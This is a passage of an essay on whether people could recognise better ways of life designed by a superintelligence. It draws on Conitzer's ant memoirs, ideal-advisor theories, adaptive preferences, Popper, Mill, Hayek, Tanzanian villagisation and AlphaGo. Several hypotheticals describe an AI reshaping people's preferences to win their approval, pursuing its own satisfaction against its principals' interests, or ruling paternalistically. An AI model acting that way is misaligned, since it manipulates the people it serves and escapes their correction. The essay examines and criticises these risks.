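Paul's parents at least share a language and a kind of brain with the people they could ask for advice. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2025), considers a much wider gap. Conitzer supposes that we succeed in aligning a superintelligence, meaning that we get it to act as people want, and asks whether people would be pleased with the result. No human can describe an option that no human could think of, so he writes seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants, in which the ants stand for people and the humans for the AI. The humans are supposed to do what the ants want, as the ants themselves understand it, and nobody may enlarge the ants' minds.

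In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear any anteater that comes near. They do these jobs much better than ants could, but they do nothing else. When the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans have no theory of disease and carry on building.

In the second case, the humans are free to act as they like, and they get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. So they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, drop them beside the colonies and spear them, sometimes after the anteaters have eaten many ants. The ants could not have foreseen this, and the humans could not explain to them what a farm is.

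In the next three memoirs, the humans follow tighter rules. In the third, they may study the world in their spare time but may help only in the old ways. They identify the fungus that is killing the ants but do nothing about it, and they have more time to study after many colonies collapse. In the fourth, they may only give the ants information. They convey where food and predators are but cannot explain an infection. In the fifth, they may act on their own theories only if the ants would recognise the action. They can lead a sick ant away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal drug, so many colonies still collapse.

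In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except change the ant hill and other parts of the ants' surroundings, which are sacred. The humans fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to protect the ants from disease, meteorites and eventually the ageing sun. The ants are much safer, but their way of life can never improve. They might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills, but the humans are not allowed to arrange it.

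In the seventh, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has given up asking the ants and interprets their behaviour instead. After some controversy, it decides that the ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop quickly. Engineers then build spaceships for the ants.

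An ant that could understand this choice would be a very different creature, so there may be no fact about what the ants would want if they understood it. The Council might then settle for giving them as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. Conitzer points out that this would reflect the Council's own view of what is good for ants more than anything the ants want. That would be so even if every member sincerely believed they were carrying out the ants' wishes.

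The memoirs also show why good results are not always enough for people to recognise a better way of life. If ants could count their dead, they could tell that an antifungal drug worked without knowing what it was. But if they counted dead anteaters instead, they would judge the farms a success. People who judged a superintelligence's arrangements by results would have to measure the right thing, and they might not be able to tell if they were measuring the wrong one.

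Moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong whatever anyone thinks, could make the Council's position easier to defend. If it is true, a superintelligence is more likely than people to discover those facts, and the Council could be correct about what is good for ants instead of imposing a preference. If it is false, the Council's mistakes can be corrected only by appeal to what ants and humans care about. Conitzer adds that people might not like the moral facts, which might turn out to favour letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with lizards. An AI could also know what was right without being inclined to do it. Moral realism would give people a reason to trust the AI's judgement, but it would not make them better at checking it.

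### If AI is only somewhat beyond people

Conitzer also considers a case less extreme than the ant comparison, in which an AI understands every subject at roughly the level a very talented person could barely reach in one subject after a lifetime of study, or that several generations could reach together. People would be clearly inferior to it, but with a lot of effort and help they could still follow its reasons and usefully contribute to decisions.

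Conitzer doubts that superintelligence would stop at what people can understand. Humans appeared very recently, so it would be surprising if they were already close to the limit of possible intelligence. It is more plausible that language and culture let human understanding keep growing, but some important things could still lie permanently beyond it. Conitzer offers quantum physics as evidence that some things may, since people still lack a good intuitive grasp of it after a century of work.

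Quantum physics is also encouraging, because it shows that people can test and use an idea they cannot visualise. Physicists cannot picture what happens to an electron, but they can predict the results of experiments extremely accurately, and engineers build lasers and computer chips that depend on the theory. However, ways of living are much harder to test than lasers.

In another of Conitzer's cases, an AI surpasses people intellectually but has no access to what being human is like. It would be in Mary's position and would need people to tell it how a new way of life felt. Its discoveries would depend partly on people recognising the improvement, because it could not know that a life was better until the people living it said so.

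### Asking a fully informed self

The Council's method has a counterpart in philosophy. According to ideal-advisor theories, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and perfectly rational version of that person would want them to pursue. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post that crazy88 co-wrote, traces the idea back to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. In its example, someone wants to drink a glass of bleach that they think is water, but their informed self would know it is bleach and advise against it. The theory relies on what the informed self would advise, rather than what it would want for itself, because the two selves have different needs. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, for instance, even though their informed self would already know.

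Such theories are attractive because they allow for mistakes and still tie a person's good to the person's own concerns. Without that tie, people would have no obvious reason to care about their own good, which Loeb (1995) describes as a kind of alienation in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*. If an ideal-advisor theory is true, a superintelligence that could simulate someone's informed self could find out what was good for them before they recognised it. A proposal called coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar idea to all of humanity.

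Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that full information accounts are unworkable. According to the LessWrong post, Sobel thinks that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Forty years as a monk, for example, would affect how someone experienced life as a gambler. To avoid this bias, the advisor might live each life in turn, forget it before the next one, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life alongside thousands of others may be very different from living it, and the procedure might drive the advisor mad. An advisor's views might also change from year to year. An advisor accustomed to perfection might even see the ordinary person as most people see someone with severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off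 dead.

Some of these objections demand too much of the advisor. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by the writer Gwern, notes that Sobel's argument requires an advisor who never makes a mistake. An advisor who is allowed mistakes need not compare every possible life perfectly. A commenter gives the example of Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, and Bob, who spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. People can tell which day is better without living both. Good lives of very different kinds are difficult to compare, and most people would have the same trouble with a proposal that was both excellent and strange.

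Another solution is to replace the single advisor with a parliament of simulated versions of the person, who have lived different lives and who vote and bargain with one another. No member then needs to live every life, but no member can compare them all either, and somebody has to decide which versions to include. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several other ways to construct an ideal self, such as having the person imagine the options vividly, removing their biases or letting them reflect for a long time. If these methods give different answers, whoever chooses the method also partly chooses what is good for the person.

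The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone should idealise a person's desires. People charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time for it to show. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would not matter. Similarly, if desires make things good, it is unclear why better-informed desires should count for more. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) defends the appeal to informed desires, although Sobel is a critic of full-information theories. Information lets people know what an option would really be like, just as cleaning the palate between ice creams lets a taster know what each flavour is like. This seems right for ice cream, but someone who tries a new life may not be able to go back to the old one unchanged, the way a taster can go back to vanilla after trying pistachio.

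According to Norlin's (1995) review of *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995), Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Rosati worries that becoming fully informed might change someone's motives so much that their informed self would be a stranger with no authority to advise them. Beaulieu replies in a 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, that people can welcome changes that come from knowing more.

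Beaulieu's reply works well for the desire to drink bleach, which nobody resents losing. It works less well for Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will change him. The young man tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. The older man might know far more about money and politics, but the younger one would still deny that this knowledge entitled the older man to speak for him.

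Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that a fully informed version of a person could not want that person to want something it would be irrational for them to want. The informed self therefore has to consider how the person could rationally come to want it, which limits its advice to what it can reliably convey. A superintelligence would have the same difficulty. If it could not convey why a new way of life was good, people might still have excellent reasons to trust it, but they would not have recognised for themselves that the life was better.

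### Approval after the fact

People who could not judge a way of life beforehand might be able to judge it after living it. Ronald Dworkin thought that a person's endorsement of their life is part of what makes it good for them. Someone who rejects this view can still treat endorsement as evidence that the life is good, but the strength of that evidence depends on what caused the endorsement.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes how people adjust their desires to what is possible without noticing, like the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster calls the resulting attitudes adaptive preferences. A villager who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have learned what city life offers, or may just have adjusted to being there. Elster thought that moving back helps to tell these apart. If the villager then prefers the village again, the preference for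 the city was probably adaptation, because someone who had learned about both places would not forget so easily.

Others can also shape people's tastes on purpose, as schools and advertisers do now. An AI that designed a way of life could do the same, by persuasion or by controlling what people grew up with. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone. If its goal were for people to approve of their lives, changing what they approved of might be the easiest way to achieve it. Drugs are the extreme case. In a comment on the post about ideal advisors, Yudkowsky writes that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, and that he does not want an AI to treat this as a reason to supply it.

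Sincere approval of a way of life isn't always evidence that it is better. Parents of a deaf child often have to decide before the child is three whether to have a cochlear implant fitted. The child may grow up glad of either decision, and the parents will love the child they have. If the parents would have been glad whichever they chose, their gladness is no evidence that they chose well. Paul mentions a similar possibility, that having a child may itself change people's preferences so that they value having one.

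Suppose a new arrangement is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. If people would come to approve of a better arrangement 90% of the time and a worse one 30% of the time, their approval raises the probability that the new one is better from 50% to 75%. If habit or deliberate shaping of their preferences raised the 30% to 90%, their approval would leave the probability at 50%.

People's later approval of a new way of life is evidence that it is better only to the extent that they would have been less likely to approve of something worse. They should have experienced both ways of life and be able to go back, because people with no alternative may learn to be content with what they have. Their tastes should not have been altered to win their approval, and they should still approve after learning how they came to do so. Any survey should include people who refused the new way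 of life or left it, because a community can look happier as its critics leave even if life there has not improved.

It also helps if people can explain their approval partly by things they cared about before. This can't be a strict requirement, because someone who has outgrown a cruel or narrow outlook may reject much of what they used to believe. But people are poor judges of how much they have changed. Molouki and colleagues (2020), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, found that people regard unwanted changes as more drastic than welcome ones. Someone who has come to love a new life may therefore feel like the same person even if their earlier self would have been appalled.

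These conditions are easy to meet when people can see that a proposal is an improvement as soon as they hear it. People approved of wheeled suitcases by standards they already had, and anyone who disliked the wheels could go back to carrying their luggage. Whether people still endorse such a proposal after trying it mainly shows whether it had side effects nobody foresaw. If people liked a new school timetable on paper but wanted the old one back after a year, that would be strong evidence against the new one.

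People's later endorsement of a change matters most when they can know the improvement only by living it. If they can reverse the change, the evidence can be quite good. For example, several families could share a household for a year, move out, and then decide whether to return. If most chose to return, including some who had been doubtful at the start, habit alone would not easily explain their choice. When people cannot go back, as after having a child or permanently changing their brain, others have to compare those who chose the change with similar people who did not. If both groups are content by their own standards, the comparison can reveal harms that both would recognise, such as illness or loneliness, but not which life is better overall.

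If an arrangement is beyond human understanding, people can endorse only the effects they notice. They could reasonably approve of living longer or feeling less afraid, but they could not tell whether the arrangement also took away something they had no concept of. They would also struggle to check whether the AI had shaped their approval, because an AI able to design such an arrangement could probably influence them without their noticing. A long record of good proposals that people had been able to check would justify some trust in the AI, but their later approval of an arrangement they could not understand would add very little to that trust.

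## What the history of social invention and social planning shows

People in the past lived without some arrangements that now seem indispensable, and they could not have judged them beforehand. History can therefore show whether better ways to live were possible before anyone had imagined them. It also shows what happened when rulers imposed a way of life they thought was better. But nobody can count the good arrangements that people have not yet found, and no past reformer or ruler was a superintelligence.

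### Inventions that people kept

In sixteenth-century Europe, most rulers believed that a country with two churches would fall apart. Decades of religious war showed that neither side could win, though they persuaded few people that the other side had a point. The Edict of Nantes, which let French Protestants worship in certain places from 1598, was closer to a truce than a declaration of principle, and Louis XIV revoked it in 1685. The Dutch Republic, whose founding treaty of 1579 promised freedom of conscience, prospered with several faiths living side by side. Europeans adopted religious toleration largely because the alternatives had failed, and many came to value it for its own sake only later.

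The modern secret ballot was deliberately designed. Roman citizens had voted on secret tablets, but British voters in the early nineteenth century still declared their choice aloud, often in front of their landlord or employer. In 1856 the Australian colonies of Victoria and South Australia introduced official ballot papers that voters marked in private, and Britain followed in 1872. John Stuart Mill, one of the century's leading political thinkers, had heard the proposal clearly explained and still opposed it. He thought a vote was a public trust, so voters should have to answer for it to their neighbours.

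Nobody designed market prices. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek describes them as something people stumbled upon without understanding. He adds that if people had not done so, they might have built a quite different civilisation, perhaps of a type nobody can imagine. We can't tell whether that civilisation would have been better.

Like kidney exchange, these cases are good evidence that people overlook better ways to live. Toleration and prices also came about without anyone searching for them, which suggests that a more capable mind searching deliberately could find more. But both took many people and a lot of trial and error, and it is not obvious that a clever thinker could have skipped the trial and error. Choosing inventions that people would not give up also biases the evidence, because people judge these inventions by values that the inventions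 helped to form.

### Popper on knowledge nobody has yet

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no society can scientifically predict how its own knowledge will grow. He also held that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge.

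Popper's argument depends mainly on its second premise, that we cannot scientifically predict the future growth of scientific knowledge. If a physicist could fully predict a theory that others would discover in thirty years, the theory would already have been discovered today. Popper claimed that the same limit applies to any scientific predictor, including a calculating machine, and to a society of many predictors. A predictor cannot work out its own future results ahead of time, because by the time it finishes the calculation it has reached those results.

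A superintelligence could still discover things before people do. It might even work out what human scholars would have found over the next century, since those discoveries would not be its own. But it could not foresee its own later discoveries, and if it helped to run a society, the society's future would depend on them. Any final blueprint it drew up for human life would therefore leave out whatever it learned afterwards.

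Popper had already argued against blueprints for society in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted utopian engineering, which rebuilds a whole society to fit an ideal, with piecemeal engineering, which changes one institution at a time to remove a definite evil. His examples included health insurance and unemployment insurance. He argued that people agree more easily about which evils are urgent than about what an ideal society would be like. If a small reform fails, they can see what went wrong and undo it, but a reformer who changes everything at once can't tell which change caused which result.

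Popper also thought that utopian reform pushes rulers towards dictatorship. Rebuilding a society takes decades and inconveniences many people, so the rulers learn to ignore complaints, including reasonable ones. Even a benevolent dictator then has trouble finding out whether a policy is working, because people are afraid to criticise it. A superintelligence could probably learn what people think without waiting for them to speak up. It would still have to tell causes apart, although it might need fewer trials than people do.

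Some good changes can't be made piecemeal. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in one night in September 1967, because switching street by street would have caused crashes. A society might also be stuck with an arrangement that any small change would make worse but a large change would improve. A superintelligence would be most useful for finding such large changes, but Popper's method is worst at testing them.

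### Mill's experiments in living

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) offers a way to test larger changes without imposing them on everyone. Mill argued that as long as people are imperfect, there should be different "experiments of living", so that anyone who wants to can learn the worth of a way of life by trying it, provided they don't injure others. Robert Nozick later described utopia as many communities that people can join and leave.

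Mill expected few of these experiments to be improvements. He thought a small number of original people would supply nearly everything new, and most others would copy what they found. The rest tend to undervalue original people because they cannot see what originality would do for them, and if they could see it beforehand, it would not be original. This is an early statement of the problem of recognition. Mill's solution was to let the original few carry out their experiments while others watched.

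Mill thought that originality gave a genius only the "freedom to point out the way", not a right to rule. He argued that the power to force others to follow would stunt their development and corrupt the genius. Such power may not corrupt a machine, but the harm to other people's development does not depend on who holds it.

The kibbutzim, Israel's communal settlements, are an example of such an experiment. In many of them, children slept in communal children's houses, away from their parents. The founders hoped this would free women from housework and raise more cooperative people. Over several decades, parents, including some who had grown up in the children's houses, decided they wanted their children at home at night, and by the end of the 1990s the kibbutzim had ended the practice. People outside could learn from the result without taking the risk, but the children had taken it without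 being asked, and the result took more than one generation to become clear.

### Hayek's knowledge problem

Hayek gave a different reason for leaving decisions to many people. In his 1945 essay on economic planning, he began by supposing that one mind knew everyone's preferences, every resource and every method of production. Finding the best use of the resources would then be a problem of pure logic. If a tonne of tin added £900 of value in a cannery and £700 in a toy factory, the planner would move tin to the cannery until an extra tonne would add the same value in either.

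Hayek objects that no single mind ever has all this information. It exists only in scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces held by different people. A panel of experts might have the scientific part, but much of the rest is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle this week or which steamer is about to sail half empty.

People also can't simply send all this knowledge to the capital. To produce statistics, officials have to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details that may matter for a decision. Circumstances also keep changing, so a plan can be out of date before anyone carries it out. Hayek concludes that the person on the spot has to decide.

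That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices supply it in compressed form. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Tin users then economise, and others look for substitutes or new supplies, although hardly any of them know what happened. Hayek calls this a marvel. He allows in passing that a single mind with all the dispersed information might conceivably have reached the same solution.

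In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek extended the argument from economics to freedom in general. He wrote, in an extract published as FEE's *The Case for Freedom* (1960), that there would be "little case for liberty" if there were omniscient men who knew our future wants as well as everything affecting our present wishes. He argued that people should be free mainly because nobody knows who will discover something useful. A freedom that only one person in a million will use may be the most valuable to everyone else, so most of the benefit a person gets from freedom comes from other people's freedom.

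### If something close to omniscient existed

Hayek could safely make this concession in 1960 because he thought the wisest person knew hardly more than the most ignorant, compared with all the knowledge a civilisation uses. A superintelligence might know much more of it than any person does. An argument for liberty that rests only on human ignorance would then weaken as the superintelligence learned more.

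Econlib (2017) calls the concession a bad overstatement and argues that the case for freedom would be strong even if everybody knew all their future wants and how they would use their freedom. This seems right. A ruler who knows exactly what people want may still not give it to them, and could use that knowledge to exploit them more easily.

The concession also would not give an omniscient machine the authority to rule. The machine could tell people what it knew, and they would be free to follow or refuse its advice when choosing a job or a school.

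Hayek adds in his next sentence that liberty makes complete foresight impossible. Free people try things that nobody expected, and their aims change as a result. A machine could therefore approach omniscience about a society either by getting better at predicting free people or by making them more predictable. The second would be easier, and it might be impossible to tell from the machine's forecasts alone which it had done. In the extract, Hayek imagines a civilisation that does only what the best available knowledge recommends. It avoids all disappointment but comes to a standstill, because nothing happens that could teach anyone something new.

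### Tanzania's planned villages

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, is the best-known account of what goes wrong when planners override local knowledge. One of its main cases is Tanzania, where the government moved most of the rural population into planned villages in the 1970s. The policy was part of *ujamaa* (roughly "familyhood"), the version of socialism favoured by the country's first president, Julius Nyerere. In 1967 Tanzania had about 12 million people, nearly 95% of them rural, and most lived in scattered hamlets.

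Many of these people shared Nyerere's aims. He argued that the government could not bring schools, hospitals, clean water or electricity to isolated homesteads, and that farmers could not use tractors unless they lived together. He also wanted to unite a country of more than 120 ethnic groups and to replace its traditional chiefs. In *The Tanzanian peasant and Ujamaa*, Spalding (1996) notes that people in Tanzania and abroad revered Nyerere for his intelligence, integrity and devotion to his people, which makes the scheme a fair test of what good intentions can achieve.

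Tanzania's villagization program began in 1967 as a call for volunteers. *Self-Reliance and the State* (Lal, 2012) dates compulsion to 1973, while *State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2025) puts the start of mandatory settlement at the end of 1969. Officials first offered schools, water and dispensaries to those who moved. Later they ordered people to move, and in some places they destroyed the old houses so that families could not return. The central government gave few instructions beyond a target date of 1976, so some district officials enforced the policy much more zealously than others.

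Tanzania's resettlement campaign was a success in numbers. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999), a review of Scott's book, reports that the government moved five million farmers and their families between 1973 and 1976. By the end of 1976, over 80% of rural Tanzanians lived in registered villages, though some had already lived in large villages. People usually moved less than 8 km, and in most places they did not resist violently. But a farmer whose fields were still 8 km away would have had to walk about three hours a day to work them.

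Scott describes the results as disastrous. Officials put many villages on poor soil or beside main roads, where the land did not suit the crops people knew how to grow. Farmers who lived far from their fields could not guard them against animals and pests. Crowding people and livestock together encouraged cholera and cattle disease, and forcing herders to bring their animals to one place ruined the pasture. Drought struck in the same years, so the villages were not the only cause of the food shortages that followed. Parliament repealed the main village law in 1982, after war with Uganda and a debt crisis had made the economy worse.

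Scott argues that the planners mistook an orderly map for an orderly society. States try to make people "legible", meaning easy to count, tax and serve, and villages in straight rows are much more legible than scattered farms. Scott uses the term "high modernism" for the planners' confidence that they could redesign society on scientific lines. This confidence becomes dangerous when the state is powerful enough to impose the design and the public is too weak to resist. The Tanzanian officials treated their own knowledge as the only useful kind and ignored what Scott calls *metis*, the practical skill that farmers gain from working a particular piece of land.

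Scott's opening example, scientific forestry in Germany, shows how hard it can be to recognise a better arrangement by its results. Foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce and pine, and the owners made more money for about a century, so an observer could have watched the scheme succeed for a whole lifetime. Then the soil deteriorated, and storms and pests did far more damage than they would have done in a mixed forest.

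Scott thinks villagisation would have done more harm if the Tanzanian state had been stronger. Farmers ran away, smuggled, traded unofficially and complied slowly, which left them some room to use what they knew. A superintelligence would probably make fewer mistakes about soil, but it would also be much better at stopping people from working around those it made.

### What Scott's account leaves out

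Lal finds Scott's picture of *ujamaa* too rigid and sinister. Villagers and officials disagreed about what the policy meant, and many people took self-reliance seriously as an ideal. The government was also divided, and it borrowed from African family life and Maoist China as well as from Western modernisation. Treating the scheme as one more case of a controlling state hides why Tanzanians supported it or tolerated it. Lal fairly corrects Scott's account of motives, but this does not show that the farms did well.

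Some of the effects were good. Only 7% of the population had completed any public schooling by 1967, while the 1978 census showed almost 90% enrolment. Carlitz and colleagues report that an earlier thesis by one of them, Philip Osafo-Kwaako, found that areas with planned villages had more schooling and better public services but lower consumption.

Carlitz and colleagues studied how the policy affected people's opinions. They compared people who were of primary school age during *ujamaa* with people slightly too young or too old, and examined how the difference varied with the share of a district's population living in the villages. This separates the effect of growing up under the policy from differences between districts and between generations. About two decades after the policy ended, those who had been schoolchildren in heavily villagised districts identified more with the nation and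 less with their ethnic group. An increase of one standard deviation in villagisation raised their national identity by 0.23 standard deviations. They also trusted the government more, were more willing to approve of one-party rule and demanded less democratic accountability.

The probable cause is the new political education in the village schools, since the effect appears only among people who attended primary school at the time. The state had moved people into a new way of life and taught their children to approve of the authority that did it. The stronger national identity may well have been good for such a diverse country. But the later approval of one-party rule is poor evidence that it was good, because the government had helped to produce that approval.

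In the London Review of Books, the economist Paul Seabright accuses Scott of favouring stories in which experts fail. As a counterexample, he describes a couple with no experience of wine who planted a vineyard in the Languedoc on the advice of two professors and were soon producing some of the most admired wine in France. More importantly, modern hygiene and public health replaced much folk wisdom and cut infant mortality dramatically. Seabright also thinks it absurd to treat scientific agriculture and Soviet collectivisation as failures of the same kind.

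DeLong similarly asks why Scott began with German forestry and not with the English agricultural revolution, when systematic experiments taught farmers how to get lasting high yields. Scott picked his cases because they failed, so they can't show how often planning fails, though they are better evidence of how it fails. Tanzanian officials could have tried the villages in a few districts first, as people would test a new crop, and let residents go home if the harvests were bad.

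### Rulers who claimed to know better

Mill defended a more extreme kind of rule by the supposedly wise than that of Nyerere, who at least belonged to the country he ruled. In *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that his principle of liberty does not apply to children or to "backward states of society". He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed to improve them and succeeded, and that liberty became appropriate only when people could improve through free and equal discussion. He had an interest in the matter, since he worked from 1823 to 1858 for the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

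Mill's exemption is uncomfortable because its wording fits a superintelligence so well. If the gap between a machine and people were like the one Mill supposed between the British and Indians, his principle would allow the machine to rule people until they had improved. Mill was wrong about Indians, who had been discussing law, religion and government for many centuries, but correcting that mistake does not refute his principle. It is safer to reject the principle, or at least to deny that a ruler may decide for itself who falls under it.

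Mill saw some of the danger. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he wrote that one people cannot really govern another, and may instead keep it as a preserve for its own use, like a farm of human cattle. As a remedy, he proposed handing the work of governing to a specialised body independent of party politics at home, but this gave the people it governed no way to remove it.

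Colonial powers later wrote similar ideas into international law. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, they promised to look after the moral and material well-being of Africans. One signatory was King Leopold II of Belgium, whose regime in the Congo used forced labour, hostage-taking and mutilation to collect rubber. After the First World War, the Covenant of the League of Nations described the well-being of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" as a sacred trust of civilisation. Under the Covenant, the League gave Tanganyika, the mainland of present-day Tanzania, to Britain.

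The colonial trustees did not turn out to be especially wise. In the late 1940s the British government tried to turn a huge area of Tanganyikan bush into peanut farms, using heavy machinery but knowing little about the soil or rainfall. It lost about £36 million before abandoning the scheme in 1951. In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared that a lack of political, economic or educational preparation should never be a pretext for delaying independence.

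Trustees decided for themselves whether they were qualified and when their wards would be ready, and they could take any complaint as a sign of immaturity. A superintelligence with the same power could do the same, and people would find its judgement of their readiness even harder to dispute.

The analogy with colonial rule fails on wisdom and motive. Colonial rulers had better weapons and ships, but they often could not speak the language of the people they ruled, and they wanted land, labour and raw materials. A superintelligence would know more than the people it advised, and it might want nothing from them. The colonial record is therefore strong evidence against believing rulers who say they know best, but much weaker evidence about what would happen under a ruler who did know best. People would still need a way to tell whether their ruler did. The company or government that controlled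 the machine might also have as much to gain as Leopold did.

### Whether advanced AI dissolves the knowledge problem

Oskar Lange and other socialist economists disputed Hayek's argument. They argued in the 1930s that a planning board could imitate a market by adjusting prices itself. In an essay published in 1967, Lange suggested that computers had made the market look like an outdated calculating device. Few economists were convinced, because calculation was only part of the problem. Planners also needed the right data, and the people who had it needed a reason to report it truthfully.

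Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) argues that powerful AI reopens the question because it affects the data as well as the calculation. An AI can record and codify skills that used to exist only in a worker's head, and it can process far more information than a human manager. In their model, summarised in Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, an organisation consists of a headquarters and local entrepreneurs. Once the entrepreneurs' knowledge can be transferred, headquarters can use it without leaving the decisions to them.

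The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the early evidence is largely consistent with this, but they describe conditions that could still favour decentralisation. They warn that economic centralisation could lead to political centralisation and give people less reason to invest in their own skills. Large firms are in some ways small planned economies, so their growth would show that planning can work on a bigger scale than before. But a planner for a whole society would lack two advantages that firms have, which are market prices to consult, such as the price of steel, and the trial of bankruptcy for those that plan badly enough.

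The opposing view is that much of the relevant knowledge does not exist until people choose. The economist James Buchanan argued in 1982 that even an omniscient designer could not reproduce the results of a market, because people's preferences are not fully formed before they choose. For example, someone looking for a flat may discover only after seeing several that they would give up a bedroom for a shorter commute. Hayek similarly wrote that free people's efforts bring about "what we shall want when we see it".

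If Buchanan means that nobody can predict such choices, his argument is too strong. A friend can often guess which flat someone will take, and a model trained on millions of similar decisions might do better. Better data and models could therefore solve much of the problem for familiar goods. They would help less with a new kind of household or school, where there are no past choices to learn from and the experience may change what people want. A superintelligence might simulate the people in enough detail to find out, but a simulation that accurate would itself be making the choices. The real people might still choose differently after learning the result.

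The economy would also become more complex. If every household and firm had a capable AI, they would find new things to do and react faster to the planner's decisions. The planner's problem would therefore get harder as its computing power grew. Whether the difficulty or the computing power would grow faster is an open question, and Hayek's essay gives no way to answer it.

Planning by machine could also erode the knowledge it depends on. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, in which people who learn about their own situation also add to shared general knowledge. For example, someone who studies investing to choose a pension learns things useful to others. If an AI recommends the right investment, MIT Stone Center explains, that person has less reason to study. The recommendation benefits them, but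 society's general knowledge grows more slowly and could eventually collapse.

This result comes from a model, and no one has observed it in practice. It would matter less if AI could replace the general knowledge that people stopped producing. An AI could plausibly do that for investing, where the facts do not depend on who studies them. It is harder to see how it could do so for ways of living, because the evidence comes from people trying them and finding out whether they like them. An AI that planned everyone's life would have less and less of this evidence, unless it left many people free to live in ways it had not recommended.

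## Unforeseen discoveries by machines in games and mathematics

AI systems have found new ways to play board games and solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, though none has yet redesigned a society. These successes are the most direct evidence that AI can discover things humans cannot foresee, because people had already studied the same games and problems carefully.

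### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The 37th move of the second game, played by AlphaGo, went against long-standing ideas about good play and surprised both Lee and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one.

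People had played Go for well over a thousand years, and strong players had studied it professionally for centuries, but they had still missed a great deal. In 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost three games to a version of AlphaGo. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that not a single human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned entirely by playing against itself, beat that version by 89 games to 11. A long human search is therefore weak evidence that little remains to find, at least in a game as complex as Go.

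### What Go players learned from the programs

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied what happened to human play afterwards. They analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, the superhuman program KataGo chose its own best alternative and estimated the chance of winning after either move. The quality score is 100 minus the difference between the two chances in percentage points. If KataGo's choice gives a 52% chance of winning and the professional's move gives 49%, the professional scores 97.

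*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) points out that a program used to grade human play must play better than humans to detect an improvement.

The quality of professional Go play changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. Players also became more original. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. This move tends to come later as the record of past games grows, but it began to come earlier after superhuman programs appeared.

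Before 2016, professionals' new moves scored on average about 0.61 points lower than their other moves. Afterwards, the other moves improved by about 0.60 points and the new ones by about 1.11, narrowing the gap to about 0.1 points.

Shin and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that the players improved only by memorising the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games are unique by move 21, so players could not have learned the right answers in advance. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommended line.

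A comparison of play before and after 2016 cannot rule out other causes, such as better online training. *Computers and chess masters* describes stronger evidence from a natural experiment in South Korea, where Go players in the army had no access to the new programs. The players in the army did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

The programs changed some parts of the game much less than others. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found only a modest, short-lived disruption to their openings. That analysis concentrates on the first two moves, so it could miss many of the changes in later moves that Shin and colleagues measured. Human players had also been moving slowly towards the programs' style for 300 years before the programs existed, so they might eventually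 have found some of these ideas themselves.

### Teaching a machine's ideas to chess champions

Go players could copy a program's moves from the screen. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract the ideas behind the moves of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess without studying human games.

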